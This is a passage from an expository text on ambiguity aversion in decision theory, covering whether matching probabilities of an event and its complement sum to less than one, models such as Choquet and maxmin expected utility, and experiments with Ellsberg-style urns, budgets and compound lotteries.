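A second experiment gives this objection some support, but its four groups of eight people were too small to settle the matter. In one story, tasters had to say whether a drink was Coke or Pepsi, which leaves no third possibility. With one report for each drink, the fitted values imply a sum of about 1.03. In another story, witnesses disagreed about whether bank robbers had spoken German or Italian, and the implied sum is about 0.83. But the sum is also about 1.03 for a story in which experts blamed a fire on either arson or a short circuit, even though fires can have other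 causes.

In a third experiment, 32 people judged reports from more and less credible sources, such as 15-year-olds and 6-year-olds who had to identify words flashed on a screen. Average θ rose from 0.19 for the more credible sources to 0.30 for the less credible ones, and the average cross-over point fell from 0.32 to 0.23, which means a lower β. Both changes make the complementary sum smaller. People who adjusted a lot in one story also tended to do so in the others.

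### Predicting choices from judgements

In the last experiment, 20 people first judged reports about either the car or the drink. Each then made nine choices between two bets for an imaginary $10 prize, one on an urn with known contents and the other on what eight witnesses or tasters had reported. The proportion of winning balls always equalled the proportion of favourable reports. Einhorn and Hogarth predicted that a person would choose the urn if their fitted S(p) was below p, the reports if it was above p, and neither if the two were equal.

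The predictions were correct for 103 of 179 choices. Guessing at random among the three answers would have given about 60. For nine of the 20 people, the predictions beat chance at the 5 percent level. However, some choices were easy to predict. When every ball wins, anyone with the slightest doubt about the witnesses should choose the urn.

The choices also give little information about the size of the shortfall. Provided θ is not zero, whether S(p) is above or below p depends only on β, so a person with θ = 0.1 and a person with θ = 1 make the same choices if they have the same β. Participants' ratings of how strongly they preferred their choice give some indication of size. The median θ was 1.35 for the drink and 0.13 for the car, and the average rating on a four-point scale was 2.39 for the drink and 1.72 for the car.

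### Non-additive weights

Schmeidler's theory has no formula for the shortfall. It takes the weights of events as given, so the complementary sum can be 0.8 for one person and 0.95 for another. The theory does provide a rule for valuing options with several outcomes, the Choquet integral. This rule counts the worst outcome in full, then adds each successive improvement multiplied by the weight of the event that the person gets at least that much.

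Suppose that utility equals money and that red and black in the unknown urn each have a weight of 0.4. A ticket pays $100 if the ball is red and $50 if it is black. The person is sure of $50 and gets another $50 if the ball is red, so the ticket is worth

50 + 0.4 × 50 = $70.

The ticket with the colours reversed is also worth $70. A mixture of half of each ticket pays $75 whatever the colour, so it is worth $75 and the person prefers it to either ticket. Someone with additive probabilities who thought the colours equally likely would value all three at $75.

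Van Oosten and Wang (2025), in *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source*, call this taste for mixtures diversification seeking, while Schmeidler called it uncertainty aversion. In the example, the gain from mixing is half the difference between the prizes multiplied by the shortfall, or ½ × $50 × 0.2 = $5. The gain is zero when the complementary sum is one.

For a person to like mixtures in general, the weights must satisfy

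W(A) + W(B) ≤ W(A or B) + W(A and B)

for all events A and B. This extends superadditivity to events that overlap, so complementary sums are again at most one.

Weights that satisfy this condition always have a core, the set of ordinary probabilities that give every event at least its weight. With weights of 0.4 for red and 0.4 for black, the core contains every probability of red from 0.4 to 0.6. If the complementary sum is one for every event, the core contains only one probability, P. Raising P(E) above the weight W(E) would push P(not-E) below W(not-E), so P equals W for every event and the weights are additive.

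### A range of probabilities

The core suggests another way to describe the same person. They may have a set of probabilities in mind, called priors, instead of a single weight for each event, and evaluate each bet using the prior that is worst for it. Itzhak Gilboa and Schmeidler set out this model, maxmin expected utility, in 1989.

Let the probability of red lie anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6. The worst case for a bet on red is 0.4. The worst case for a bet on black is 0.6 red, which also leaves a chance of 0.4. The complementary sum is 0.8. More generally, if the range runs from l to h, the sum is

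l + (1 − h) = 1 − (h − l),

so the shortfall is the width of the range. It vanishes only if the person has narrowed the range to a single number.

The predicted shortfall depends on the range of mixes the person considers. If the person allowed for every mix that Ellsberg's unknown urn might hold, both colours would have a weight of zero, and the person would prefer even a known 1 percent chance to a bet on either colour. Few people would make that choice, so a plausible prediction needs a narrower range than the urn's description provides. The model does not specify how much narrower.

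A milder version gives some weight to the best case as well. Write α for the weight on the worst case. If α is 0.75 and the range is again 0.4 to 0.6, red has a weight of

0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.45.

Black has the same weight, and the sum is 0.9. The general formula is

1 − (2α − 1)(h − l).

The sum is now one if the range is a single number or α is one half, and exceeds one if α is below one half. A sum of 0.9 could therefore come from someone who considers only the worst case in a range from 0.45 to 0.55, or from someone who thinks every mix is possible but has α = 0.55. Van Oosten and Wang likewise point out that a set of priors in the maxmin model represents both how much ambiguity a person perceives and a strong aversion to it.

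Choices about unlikely events partly distinguish these models. A person who considers only the worst case never prefers an ambiguous bet to a known chance within their range of probabilities for the event. A person with α below one may prefer the ambiguous bet if the range extends much further above the known chance than below it. For example, if the known chance is 0.1 and the range runs from 0 to 0.5, α = 0.75 gives the ambiguous event a weight of 0.125, which is higher than the known chance.

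### Preferring a source and being insensitive to it

Amos Tversky and Craig Fox grouped events by source, meaning the mechanism that produces them, such as draws from one urn or the weather in one city. People may prefer to bet on one source rather than another, and they may separately respond less to changes in likelihood in one source than in another.

Tversky and Wakker define source preference by comparing the complements of events. A person prefers source K to source U if, whenever an event from K has the same weight as an event from U, the complement of the K event weighs at least as much as the complement of the U event.

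Let K be known chances. If an ambiguous event E has a matching probability of m(E), its weight is the weight of that known chance. Preferring known chances then requires the complement of E to weigh no more than a known chance of 1 − m(E). In matching probabilities,

m(not-E) ≤ 1 − m(E), or m(E) + m(not-E) ≤ 1.

A person therefore prefers known chances to an ambiguous source if and only if the matching probabilities of an event and its complement in that source never sum to more than one. The paired test detects this source preference, and the shortfall measures how strong it is.

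Insensitivity involves comparisons between events that are not complements. Let E and F be events that cannot both occur. A person who is less sensitive to the ambiguous source than to known chances has

m(E or F) ≤ m(E) + m(F),

provided "E or F" is not close to certain. A parallel condition covers steps down from certainty, with the proviso that what remains is not close to impossible:

m(not-E) − m(neither E nor F) ≤ 1 − m(not-F).

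These are the conditions of bounded subadditivity, applied to the matching probabilities of events instead of the weights of known chances. Wakker (2004), in *On the Composition of Risk Preference and Belief*, proved that these conditions hold if and only if the person is less sensitive to the ambiguous source than to risk.

Tversky and Fox found that people can prefer to bet on the source of uncertainty to which they are less sensitive. Students at Stanford, near San Francisco, preferred bets on San Francisco temperatures to bets on known chances, and known chances to bets on Beijing temperatures. But they were less sensitive to the temperatures in both cities than to known chances. Tversky and Wakker report that an index of sensitivity, which equals one under expected utility, had a median of 0.72 for known chances, 0.50 for San Francisco and 0.42 for Beijing.

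The index combines two measures of departure from additivity. For events A and B that cannot both occur, they are

D = W(A) + W(B) − W(A or B);

D′ = [1 − W(not-B)] − [W(A or B) − W(A)].

D shows how much more B counts when it starts from impossibility than when it is added to A. D′ shows the same for the step from "not-B" to certainty. Subtracting one from the other leaves

D − D′ = W(B) + W(not-B) − 1.

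The complementary sum of the weights depends only on the difference between D and D′, and is below one whenever D′ is larger. The sensitivity index subtracts the average of D and the average of D′ from one, so it falls when either grows.

The medians for D and D′ were 0.27 and 0.23 for San Francisco, 0.11 and 0.14 for known chances, and 0.28 and 0.32 for Beijing. These medians imply complementary sums of roughly 1.04, 0.97 and 0.96, which rank the three sources in the same order as the students' preferences. The sums are approximate because the difference between two medians need not equal the median difference.

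### Where belief comes in

Matching probabilities come from choices, so they may differ from beliefs. One way to separate the two is to ask people directly how likely an event is. In Tversky and Fox's two-stage model, a person first judges the probability of an ambiguous event and then weights this judgement as if it were a known chance, so the judged probability equals the matching probability.

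Support theory, which Tversky and Derek Koehler published in 1994, describes the judgements. It assigns each description of an event a level of support, s, reflecting the strength of the evidence that comes to mind. The judged probability of E is

s(E) / [s(E) + s(not-E)].

The judged probability of not-E has the same denominator, with s(not-E) as the numerator, so the judged probabilities of E and not-E always sum to one. Judged probabilities can still fail to be additive, because "not-E" can have less support than the separate possibilities it covers have combined. Suppose that in a three-horse race, each horse has a support of 1, but "one of the other two horses wins" has a support of only 1.6. The judged probability that a given horse wins is then 1/2.6, or about 0.38, and the judged probability that it loses is about 0.62. The three horses' judged probabilities of winning therefore sum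 to about 1.15.

Together, support theory and the two-stage model predict no shortfall for complements. If someone's judgements follow support theory and they still choose the known urn for both colours, the shortfall must arise in choice, not in belief. Wakker argues similarly about Ellsberg's urns that if beliefs in complementary events should sum to one, matching probabilities that sum to less cannot reflect belief alone. He suggests a third stage between judging a probability and weighting it, which would include source preference. But he leaves open whether this stage belongs to a person's basic tastes, since suspicion about the experimenter or a feeling of incompetence might produce it.

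Fox, Rogers and Tversky (1996), in *Options Traders Exhibit Subadditive Decision Weights*, found that professional options traders priced bets with known chances at their expected value, so the weighting of known chances plays little part in their case. But their prices for bets on future stock values violated expected utility. Fox and colleagues attribute this to judged probabilities that are subadditive in the mathematicians' sense. If the traders' judgements follow support theory, their prices for a bet on an event and a bet on its complement should still add up to the full prize.

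In Einhorn and Hogarth's model, the shortfall arises earlier, in the estimate itself, so judged probabilities of complements should also sum to less than one. Their witness experiments seem to confirm this, but part of the result could be due to subjects allowing for a third colour or a third language. A better test would ask the same people for both judgements and choices about an event and its exact complement. If only the choices showed a shortfall, the estimate could not be its cause.

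### One person, two kinds of subadditivity

A straight line is enough to show how source preference and insensitivity combine. Let P be an additive probability, and let a person's matching probability for an ambiguous event be

m = 0.6P + 0.15,

except that impossible events get zero and certain events get one. The sum for an event and its complement is 0.6 + 2 × 0.15 = 0.90, whatever the value of P. For three equally likely events that cover every possibility, each has a matching probability of 0.6 × ⅓ + 0.15 = 0.35, and the three sum to 1.05.

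This person is subadditive in Einhorn and Hogarth's sense because the complementary sum is below one. They are also subadditive in the mathematicians' sense because the matching probabilities of any two of the three events sum to 0.70, which is more than the 0.55 for the event that one or the other occurs.

Comparing this person with three others shows what each part of the formula does:

| Matching probability | When P = 0.1 | When P = 0.5 | Event and complement | Three equally likely events |
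|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.9P | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.6P + 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.20 |
| 0.6P + 0.15 | 0.21 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 1.05 |

The person with 0.6P + 0.20 is insensitive to likelihood but has no source preference, so the complementary sum is one. The person with 0.9P prefers known chances at every level of likelihood. In a two-colour urn, this person makes the same choices as the one with 0.6P + 0.15, because both give each colour a matching probability of 0.45. Their choices differ when the event is unlikely. If P is 0.10 and the alternative is a known 10 percent chance, the person with 0.9P takes the known bet, because their matching probability is 0.09, and the person with 0.6P + 0.15 takes the ambiguous one, because theirs is 0.21.

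According to *Source Theory* (Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2023), a formula like this makes sense only if the person's choices within one source depend on events solely through P. The way they weight P may change from source to source. P is the probability the person would use if they were neutral towards ambiguity, which *Source Theory* calls the belief of a "Bayesian twin". It need not be the person's own belief. The slope and height of the line then describe the person's attitude to the source.

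Multiple priors can produce the same line. Suppose the person considers every probability from 0.6P to 0.6P + 0.4 and puts a weight of 0.625 on the worst case. The matching probability is

0.625 × 0.6P + 0.375 × (0.6P + 0.4) = 0.6P + 0.15.

For an event with P = 0.5, the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. On this reading, insensitivity is the width of the range, 0.4, and reflects how much ambiguity the person perceives, while the weight on the worst case reflects how much they dislike it. A shortfall requires both a range with some width and a weight above 0.5. Here the weight is 0.625, so the shortfall is (2 × 0.625 − 1) × 0.4 = 0.10. *Source Theory* also links insensitivity to perceived ambiguity, but adds that insensitivity depends on cognitive ability too. Two people with the same information could then have different ranges.

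Choices outside the urn can show both kinds of subadditivity at work. Tversky and Wakker describe three problems that 113 stockbrokers answered about the afternoon temperature in New York on a day in April:

| Problem | Larger prize, $5,000 | Smaller prize, $2,000 | Share choosing the larger prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If below 60 degrees | If 70 degrees or above | 65% |
| 2 | If above 80 degrees | If below 70 degrees | 58% |
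| 3 | If below 60 or above 80 degrees | For certain | 32% |

The third problem combines the first two, since "70 or above" and "below 70" together cover every temperature. An additive person who takes the larger prize in the first two problems must take it in the third. The most common set of answers, from 31 percent of the brokers, was to take it in the first two and then choose the certain $2,000. Write W(cold) and W(hot) for the weights of a temperature below 60 and above 80. These answers require that

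W(cold) + W(hot) > W(cold or hot), or W(70 or above) + W(below 70) < 1,

or both. The first inequality is subadditivity in the mathematicians' sense and the second is a complementary sum below one. Tversky and Wakker expect both to hold, but these answers do not show how much each contributes.

### Matching probabilities as the whole ambiguity attitude

Caution about known chances can still get mixed up with caution about unknown ones. Van Oosten and Wang separate the two by writing the weight of each event E as W(E) = w(m(E)), where m(E) is the event's matching probability and w gives the weight of that known chance. They apply Schmeidler's stepwise rule to options with several outcomes. They derive this model from assumptions about choices, taking as given a source of events with known chances, and prove that m fully describes a person's attitude to ambiguity. One person is more averse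 to ambiguity than another exactly when the first person's matching probability is no higher than the second's for any event, even if the two differ in their utilities or in how they weight known chances. A person is neutral towards ambiguity exactly when m is additive, in which case every complementary sum is one.

In this model, a taste for mixtures no longer implies that matching probabilities sum to less than one. Suppose a person gives a known chance p a weight of p², so a known half has a weight of only 0.25. If their matching probability for each colour in the unknown urn is √0.5, or about 0.71, each colour has a weight of 0.5. The person therefore prefers a bet on either colour to a known half, and the two matching probabilities sum to 1.41. Yet they value mixtures of bets on the known urn, because they are cautious about known chances, and they do not mind mixtures of bets on the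 unknown one. Van Oosten and Wang construct a complete set of preferences with these features, in which the person always finds a mixture of two equally good options at least as good as either.

Their definition of ambiguity aversion is also stricter than a test on complements. It requires that some additive probability give every event at least its matching probability, so no complementary sum can exceed one. The person with m = 0.6P + 0.15 meets that condition on sums, since every complementary sum is 0.90, and by Tversky and Wakker's definition prefers known chances to the ambiguous source. The same person fails the stricter definition, because three equally likely events would each need a probability of at least 0.35, for a total of 1.05.

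## Experiments with choices on both sides of an urn

The models allow complementary sums below one, equal to one and above one, so only experiments can show how common each is. In an early test by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky (1974), 80 percent of participants were ambiguity averse even after the researchers told them about Ellsberg's paradox, according to *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference*. The choices were hypothetical, but people who still answer this way after learning about the paradox are probably not just making a mistake.

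Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve (2012), in *How much ambiguity aversion?*, write that researchers commonly report 60 to 70 percent of participants to be ambiguity averse. They add that some experiments reach high figures by asking only one question. Liu and Colman (2009), for example, offered a choice between a bet on red from an urn with a known one-half chance and a bet on red from an unknown urn with a somewhat larger prize. The larger prize gives indifferent participants a reason to choose the unknown urn, but others may still avoid it because they believe it contains few red balls. Charness, Karni and Levin, who let participants choose their own colour, classed only 8.1 percent as ambiguity averse.

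### Two indifference points for each person

Binmore and colleagues measured how strongly people prefer a known chance to an unknown one. They replaced the urn with a deck of cards, some red and the rest black or white in an unknown mix. Participants chose between betting on red and betting on black, and between betting on "black or white" and betting on "red or white". When a third of the cards are red, this is Ellsberg's three-colour problem.

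The experimenters then varied the share of red cards. Almost anyone would rather bet on black if the deck has hardly any red cards, and on red if half the deck is red. The person is indifferent between the two bets at some share in between, r₁. In the other choice, more red cards make "red or white" more attractive, and the person is indifferent at a share r₂.

An additive person has r₁ = r₂, because both choices depend only on whether red is likelier than black.

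Suppose r₁ is 0.29 and r₂ is 0.37. If a third of the deck is red, this person bets on red rather than black, because 0.33 is above 0.29. They also bet on "black or white" rather than "red or white", because 0.33 is below 0.37. They choose the risky bet on both sides, so their matching probabilities for black and for its complement, "red or white", sum to less than one. They make the same choices for every deck whose share of red lies between r₁ and r₂.

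Three choices placed r₁ in one of eight ranges between 0 and ½, and three more did the same for r₂. The first deck was always one-third red. Someone who bet on red then saw a deck with fewer red cards, and someone who bet on black saw one with more. Each participant made 24 choices, which gave four pairs of estimates, and played two of the chosen bets for money. To reduce suspicion, the experimenters counted out a practice deck in front of the participants and shuffled it by machine.

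### Why equal chances fitted best

According to the principle of insufficient reason, people should treat black and white as equally likely if they have no reason to favour either. A person who follows it and has additive probabilities will have r₁ = r₂ = ⅓. About a third of the observations fell in the four cells around that point, out of 64, compared with the sixteenth expected from random answers.

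Someone who considers only the worst possible mix would have r₁ = 0 and r₂ = ½, but this prediction did no better than random answers. Milder ambiguity aversion also added little predictive power for the full sample. When Binmore and colleagues excluded observations in which r₁ and r₂ were close, however, ambiguity aversion predicted the rest better than chance in two of the three versions of the experiment. Averaged over each participant's four estimates, the gap r₂ − r₁ had a mean of only 0.011 but ranged from −0.41 to 0.46 across participants.

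Binmore and colleagues also fitted a model in which everyone has r₁ = r₂ but sometimes gives the wrong answer. In the best fit, the average indifference point was 0.312, and people made more errors towards the known chance than away from it. They chose the known chance 90 percent of the time when they truly preferred it, and the unknown chance 80 percent of the time when they truly preferred that. A version with equal error rates was rejected at the 10 percent significance level but not at the 5 percent level. The researchers conclude that there was modest ambiguity aversion.

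The four cells around one third are wide enough, however, to include people whose complementary sums are clearly below one. Take someone who considers every mix of black and white possible, and puts a weight of 0.55 on the worst case and 0.45 on the best. In a deck that is one-third red, the chance of black lies between 0 and ⅔, and the chance of "red or white" lies between ⅓ and 1. The matching probabilities are

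black: 0.55 × 0 + 0.45 × ⅔ = 0.30;

red or white: 0.55 × ⅓ + 0.45 × 1 = 0.63.

These sum to 0.93. Yet this person has r₁ = 0.31 and r₂ = 0.35, which falls in a cell that Binmore and colleagues count in favour of insufficient reason. The same is true for weights on the worst case up to 0.6, where the sum is 0.87. For people like this, values of r₁ and r₂ near one third rule out a sum far below 1, but not one slightly below it.

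The answers about the first deck show how much depends on asking both questions. These are the shares of observations in which participants took the known chance:

| Version | Red rather than black | "Black or white" rather than "red or white" |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 53% | 65% |
| London, first version | 68% | 46% |
| London, second version | 73% | 48% |

If the second London version had asked only the question about red and black, it would have seemed to show that 73 percent were ambiguity averse. But participants took the known chance in the other question only 48 percent of the time, so at most 48 percent of the observations can have been risky on both sides. Ties also affect how to interpret these shares, because someone who follows the principle of insufficient reason is indifferent in both choices when a third of the deck is red. Such people would produce shares near one half if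 they picked at random.

Binmore and colleagues suggest that people spot ambiguity more easily in a bet on a single colour. In a bet on "black or white", a person has to notice that the two unknown chances add up to a known one. The wording used at Harvard, "not-red" and "not-black", may have made this easier. In London, the experimenters named the two winning colours instead, and fewer people took the known chance.

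The change of wording cannot easily explain the whole difference, because the share choosing red rose from 53 to 68 percent even though the bets on red and on black had the same wording in both places. The participants also differed. Those at Harvard were mostly American, and about a third were students. Those in London were mostly British and seven years younger on average, and about two thirds were students. The second London version dropped the bets on white alone so that participants could not offset a bet on black with one on white. The results changed little.

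Whichever explanation is right, people's answers seem to depend on details that should not matter. Voorhoeve, Binmore and colleagues (2016) revisited this subject in *Ambiguity attitudes, framing, and consistency*. Kratochvíl, Jiroušek and colleagues (2026), in *An Anonymized Urn-Based Experimental Dataset on Decision-Making under Risk and Ambiguity*, have published data that researchers can also use to look for changes over time. The data cover 4,486 decisions, and 15 of the online participants took part four times. These participants mostly named a stake for each urn instead of choosing between urns. Higher stakes improved their chance of getting to play, so a stake is only a rough measure of what the bet was worth to them.

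### Dividing money over three states

In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) reanalysed an experiment by Ahn and co-authors (2014) that collected more information from each person than a paired test does. Each of the 154 participants divided a budget among three accounts 50 times. Each account paid out only if its own state occurred, and the prices of the accounts changed every time. State 2 had a known chance of one third, like red in Ellsberg's three-colour urn. States 1 and 3 shared the other two thirds in unknown proportions, like black and yellow.

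Dembo and colleagues show how a pair of mirror-image budgets can work as an Ellsberg test. Suppose that a person makes these purchases:

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First budget, price per token | 1 | 2 | 3 | |
| First budget, tokens bought | 20 | 30 | 10 | 110 |
| Second budget, price per token | 3 | 2 | 1 | |
| Second budget, tokens bought | 10 | 30 | 20 | 110 |

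In the first budget, the person could have bought 30 tokens for state 1 and 20 for state 2, which would have cost only 100. If they thought state 1 was at least as likely as state 2, this would have given them at least as good a chance of the larger payment and left money over. Their actual purchase therefore implies they give state 1 a probability below one third. By the same reasoning, their purchase in the second budget implies they give state 3 a probability below one third. But the two probabilities must sum to two thirds, so no single set of probabilities fits both purchases.

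However, states 1 and 3 are not complements. The pair of choices shows that the person's probabilities are not additive, but we need a model to infer the sum of the probabilities of an event and its complement.

One of the models that Dembo and colleagues tested gives state 2 a weight of ⅓. Of the two unknown states, the one with the lower payment gets a weight of ⅔α and the other gets ⅔(1 − α). If α is one half, this is expected utility with equal probabilities. If α is higher, the person is ambiguity averse and will often buy equal amounts for states 1 and 3, which makes the unknown proportions irrelevant. This is the model described earlier that weights the worst and best cases. With a range from 0 to ⅔ for the chance of state 1, the complementary sum is

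1 − ⅔(2α − 1),

which is below one whenever α is above one half. Dembo and colleagues call this the "kinked" model, after the shape of its indifference curves.

They compared it with probabilistic sophistication. In this model, the person treats all three states as equally likely but need not maximise expected utility. For instance, the person may give extra weight to whichever state pays least, even if that is the one with the known chance.

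Hardly anyone is perfectly consistent over 50 decisions, so Dembo and colleagues gave each model a score for each person. A score of 0.95 means that the person's choices fit the model once every budget is treated as 5 percent smaller. Only 20 of the 154 people were perfectly consistent with maximising any utility function at all, and none were perfectly consistent with expected utility. These are the shares of people whose scores exceeded three thresholds:

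| Model | Above 0.85 | Above 0.90 | Above 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 54% | 29% | 14% |
| Kinked | 71% | 40% | 16% |
| Probabilistic sophistication | 66% | 45% | 22% |
| Any model that treats states 1 and 3 alike and respects the known chances | 83% | 68% | 38% |

The kinked model scored higher for 66 people (42.9 percent), probabilistic sophistication scored higher for 69 (44.8 percent), and the two tied for 19 (12.3 percent). The sample can split this way because the models depart from expected utility in different directions, and people differ in which departure they make. Some people evened out their amounts for the two unknown states. One of them scored 0.66 under expected utility and 0.85 under the kinked model. Dembo and colleagues also found a weaker tendency to even out amounts between an unknown state and the known one, which suggests a general fear of low payments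 rather than a dislike of unknown chances.

We cannot conclude that 43 percent of the participants had complementary sums below one, because the kinked model also covers people who like ambiguity, whose α is below one half, and the comparison counts even a tiny lead in the score. The comparison is also uneven, because the kinked model adds a single parameter to expected utility, while probabilistic sophistication does not specify how the person combines the probabilities.

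The best-fitting values of α suggest that most shortfalls were small. The median was slightly above one half, most values lay between 0.45 and 0.60, and nearly all were below 0.65. In the kinked model, an α of 0.45 gives a complementary sum of 1.07, an α of 0.60 gives 0.87, and an α of 0.65 gives 0.80.

Part of the failure of expected utility is unrelated to ambiguity. In a separate experiment, 168 people faced the same kind of budgets, but with three states that each had a known probability of one third. Their scores for expected utility did not differ significantly from those of the 154 participants. But the better fit from allowing for ambiguity did not come only from the model's added flexibility. Dembo and colleagues simulated people who chose at random but were as consistent with equal probabilities as the real participants. Letting the weights of the unknown states vary improved the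 fit more for the real participants than for the simulated ones.

### Unknown chances or compound lotteries

A bet on the unknown urn can be seen as a two-stage gamble, in which chance first determines the mix of balls and then which ball is drawn. People may dislike such gambles, or misjudge their odds, even when they know the chances at both stages. To test this, Halevy (2007), in *Ellsberg Revisited*, asked people to pick a colour to bet on for each of four ten-ball urns and name the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. The prize was 2 Canadian dollars for 104 participants and 20 Canadian dollars for another 38.

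| Urn | Contents | Average price, $2 prize | Average price, $20 prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 red and 5 black | $1.06 | $8.37 |
| 2 | Unknown mix | $0.88 | $6.66 |
| 3 | Any number of red from 0 to 10, all equally likely | $0.93 | $7.25 |
| 4 | All red or all black, equally likely | $0.95 | $7.74 |

In urns 1, 3 and 4, each colour has a known chance of one half once the two stages are combined. Someone who combines them correctly (economists call this reducing a compound lottery) should price these three urns equally. Each person priced only one colour per urn, so this is not a paired test. But people chose that colour, so someone with additive probabilities who reduces compound lotteries should value urn 2 at least as highly as urn 1.

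Halevy found that 28 of the 142 people gave urns 1 and 2 the same price, and 22 of these also priced urns 1, 3 and 4 alike. Of the 114 who priced urns 1 and 2 differently, only one priced urns 1, 3 and 4 alike.

A model by Uzi Segal (1987) shows how two-stage thinking could produce a complementary sum below one. Suppose a person gives a known chance p a weight of p², so a known chance of one half has a weight of 0.25. They think the unknown urn has a one-quarter chance of being all red, a one-quarter chance of being all black and a one-half chance of being evenly split. For a bet on red, the all-red urn is worth 1, the evenly split urn 0.25 and the all-black urn 0.

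The person then weighs these values as a second gamble. They have a three-quarters chance of getting at least 0.25, and a one-quarter chance of getting a further 0.75. The bet is worth

0.25 × (¾)² + 0.75 × (¼)² = 0.1875.

A known chance of 0.43 has the same weight, because 0.43² is about 0.1875. Black has the same matching probability, so the complementary sum is about 0.87. Yet combining the two stages of this person's beliefs gives each colour a probability of one half. Choices between the known and the unknown urn cannot distinguish this person from someone who has additive beliefs, reduces compound lotteries and dislikes missing information. Telling the two apart requires urns like Halevy's, in which people know the chances at both stages.

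Participants differed in how they responded to two stages of chance. Halevy assigned 58 people to a group that fits Segal's model. In the $2 experiment, this group priced urn 1 at $1.11 and urn 4 at $1.07 on average, but priced urn 3, the only one of the three with chance at both stages, at only $0.85. Another 58 people fit models in which prices change steadily as more of the chance moves to the first stage. Their average prices were $1.04 for urn 1, $0.96 for urn 3 and $0.79 for urn 4. The grouping is approximate because 47 people's prices matched neither pattern exactly, and Halevy placed them by allowing for errors.

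Errors could also account for some of the link between ambiguity and compound lotteries. Someone whose prices vary by a few cents through error will price urns 1 and 2 differently and will also not give urns 1, 3 and 4 the same price. Halevy showed that the link remains without the 17 people who priced every urn at exactly half the prize, but errors among the rest could still contribute to it.

Berger and Bosetti, in *Ellsberg re-revisited*, let people choose between urns or say they were indifferent, instead of using prices. They also made the two-stage gamble as simple as possible, with a coin toss deciding whether an urn held 100 red or 100 black balls. Their participants were 189 students in Milan and 91 people at the 2015 United Nations climate conference in Paris. Most of them treated the coin-toss urn as equivalent to an urn with 50 balls of each colour, but they were not neutral towards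 an urn with an unknown mix.

For another of their urns, one expert said that all the balls were red and another said that all were black. This urn has the same two stages as the coin-toss urn, but nobody states the chance that each expert is right. People's attitudes to ambiguity were much more closely related to how they treated the experts' urn than to how they treated the coin-toss urn.

Trouble with compound lotteries therefore cannot be the only source of the shortfall, at least when the lotteries are easy, though it may still contribute when they are harder. Berger and Bosetti mention two other studies with results like Halevy's, and one by Abdellaoui et al. (2015) that found a weaker link, in which some engineers who reduced compound lotteries were still not neutral towards ambiguity.

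### When nobody knows what is in the urn

*Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* tested whether people avoid the unknown urn because the experimenter knows more about it. Participants filled the urns themselves by each sending the others one of two symbols, such as a heart or a smiley. They then valued four bets, two on a fair coin and two on which symbol most of the other participants had sent. The experiment had 418 participants in 16 sessions in Zurich, and bets on the symbols were more popular than bets on the coin in 14 of those sessions.

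Participants had no financial reason to rank these bets truthfully, so five further sessions paid €4 for a correct bet. This time the computer drew a ball from a virtual urn that held the symbols the others had sent. Participants again bet on the symbols more often than on the coin. If they had been indifferent and picked at random, the bets would have split evenly.

This result shows that a preference for known chances can disappear, but not that complementary sums return to one. Each person made a single choice and could pick their favourite symbol. In the unpaid sessions, people were about 48 percentage points more likely to bet on a symbol if they had sent it themselves, perhaps because they assumed that others shared their taste. Someone with a favourite symbol may bet on it rather than on the coin even if their complementary sum is below one. The article itself suggests that people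 may have been slightly ambiguity averse but thought the symbols offered better odds. A paired test would have to offer each person a choice between the heart and a known chance, and then between the smiley and a known chance.

Other experiments without an informed experimenter have had mixed results. Li, Turmunkh and Wakker (2020) also let fellow participants fill the urn and found no ambiguity aversion. Oechssler and Roomets (2015) used a mechanical device. Balls bounced down a slope past nails that volunteers had hammered in without knowing why, and where the balls landed determined the contents of the urn. Most participants were still ambiguity averse, at about the same rate as with an ordinary unknown urn. *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* objects that Oechssler and Roomets told participants that the device was meant to make the contents unpredictable, which may have put them off.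 However, people can also guess what other people will choose more easily than where a ball will bounce. The participants who filled their own urns may have bet on them because they had a favourite, rather than because they no longer feared the experimenter.

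## Counting answers within and between people

In the second London version of the experiment by Binmore and colleagues, people made the risky choice, taking the known chance, in both questions in at least 21 percent and at most 48 percent of the pairs of answers. The minimum is 48 − 27 = 21 percent because people passed up the known chance in the question about red and black in only 27 percent of the pairs.

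### What two group percentages reveal

Let a be the share of people who take the risky bet when an event wins, and b the share who take it when the complement wins. Write R for the share who are risky on both sides and A for the share who are ambiguous on both sides. The rest switch urns. A share x take the risky bet only on the event, and a share y only on the complement. Then

a = R + x, b = R + y, and R + A + x + y = 1.

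Adding the first two equations and subtracting the third gives

a + b − 1 = R − A.

The left side requires only group percentages, so an experimenter can put each question to a different group of people. The result is the excess of one kind of violation over the other. R itself can be anywhere from a + b − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of a and b.

Suppose 60 percent take the risky bet in each question. All three of these groups fit:

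| | Risky on both sides | Ambiguous on both sides | Switch urns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| Group 2 | 36% | 16% | 48% |
| Group 3 | 60% | 40% | 0% |

Most people in group 1 choose as additive probabilities require, but nobody in group 3 does. When a and b sum to exactly one, they leave individual choices just as unclear. If both are 50 percent, everyone may switch between the risky and ambiguous bets, or half the group may choose the risky bet on both sides while the other half chooses the ambiguous bet on both.

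If a + b is above one and nobody makes mistakes, some people must be risky on both sides, even if different people answered the two questions. But an experimenter needs both answers from each person to learn how many such people there are, who they are, and whether others violate additivity in the opposite direction. For example, the experimenter has to identify the people who are risky on both sides before testing whether they also misjudge compound lotteries.

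A between-subject experiment recovers the distribution of answers to each question separately, while a within-subject experiment also recovers how each person's answers are related (List 2025, *The Experimentalist Looks Within*). List illustrates this with six sports-card dealers who each quoted one price to a man and one to a woman. The women's quotes were $10 higher on average. Three dealers quoted the woman more, one quoted her less and two quoted the same. Using only each dealer's first quote, as in a between-subject experiment, the gap would have been $1.67, and the data would not have shown how many dealers treated women worse.

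Averages can also make several kinds of people look like one. In the budget experiment that Dembo and colleagues reanalysed, 50 percent of people score above 0.90 when each person is matched with whichever fits them better, the kinked model or probabilistic sophistication. That share is higher than either model reaches alone, but some of the gain is automatic, because picking the better of two models can't lower anyone's score.

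### Errors

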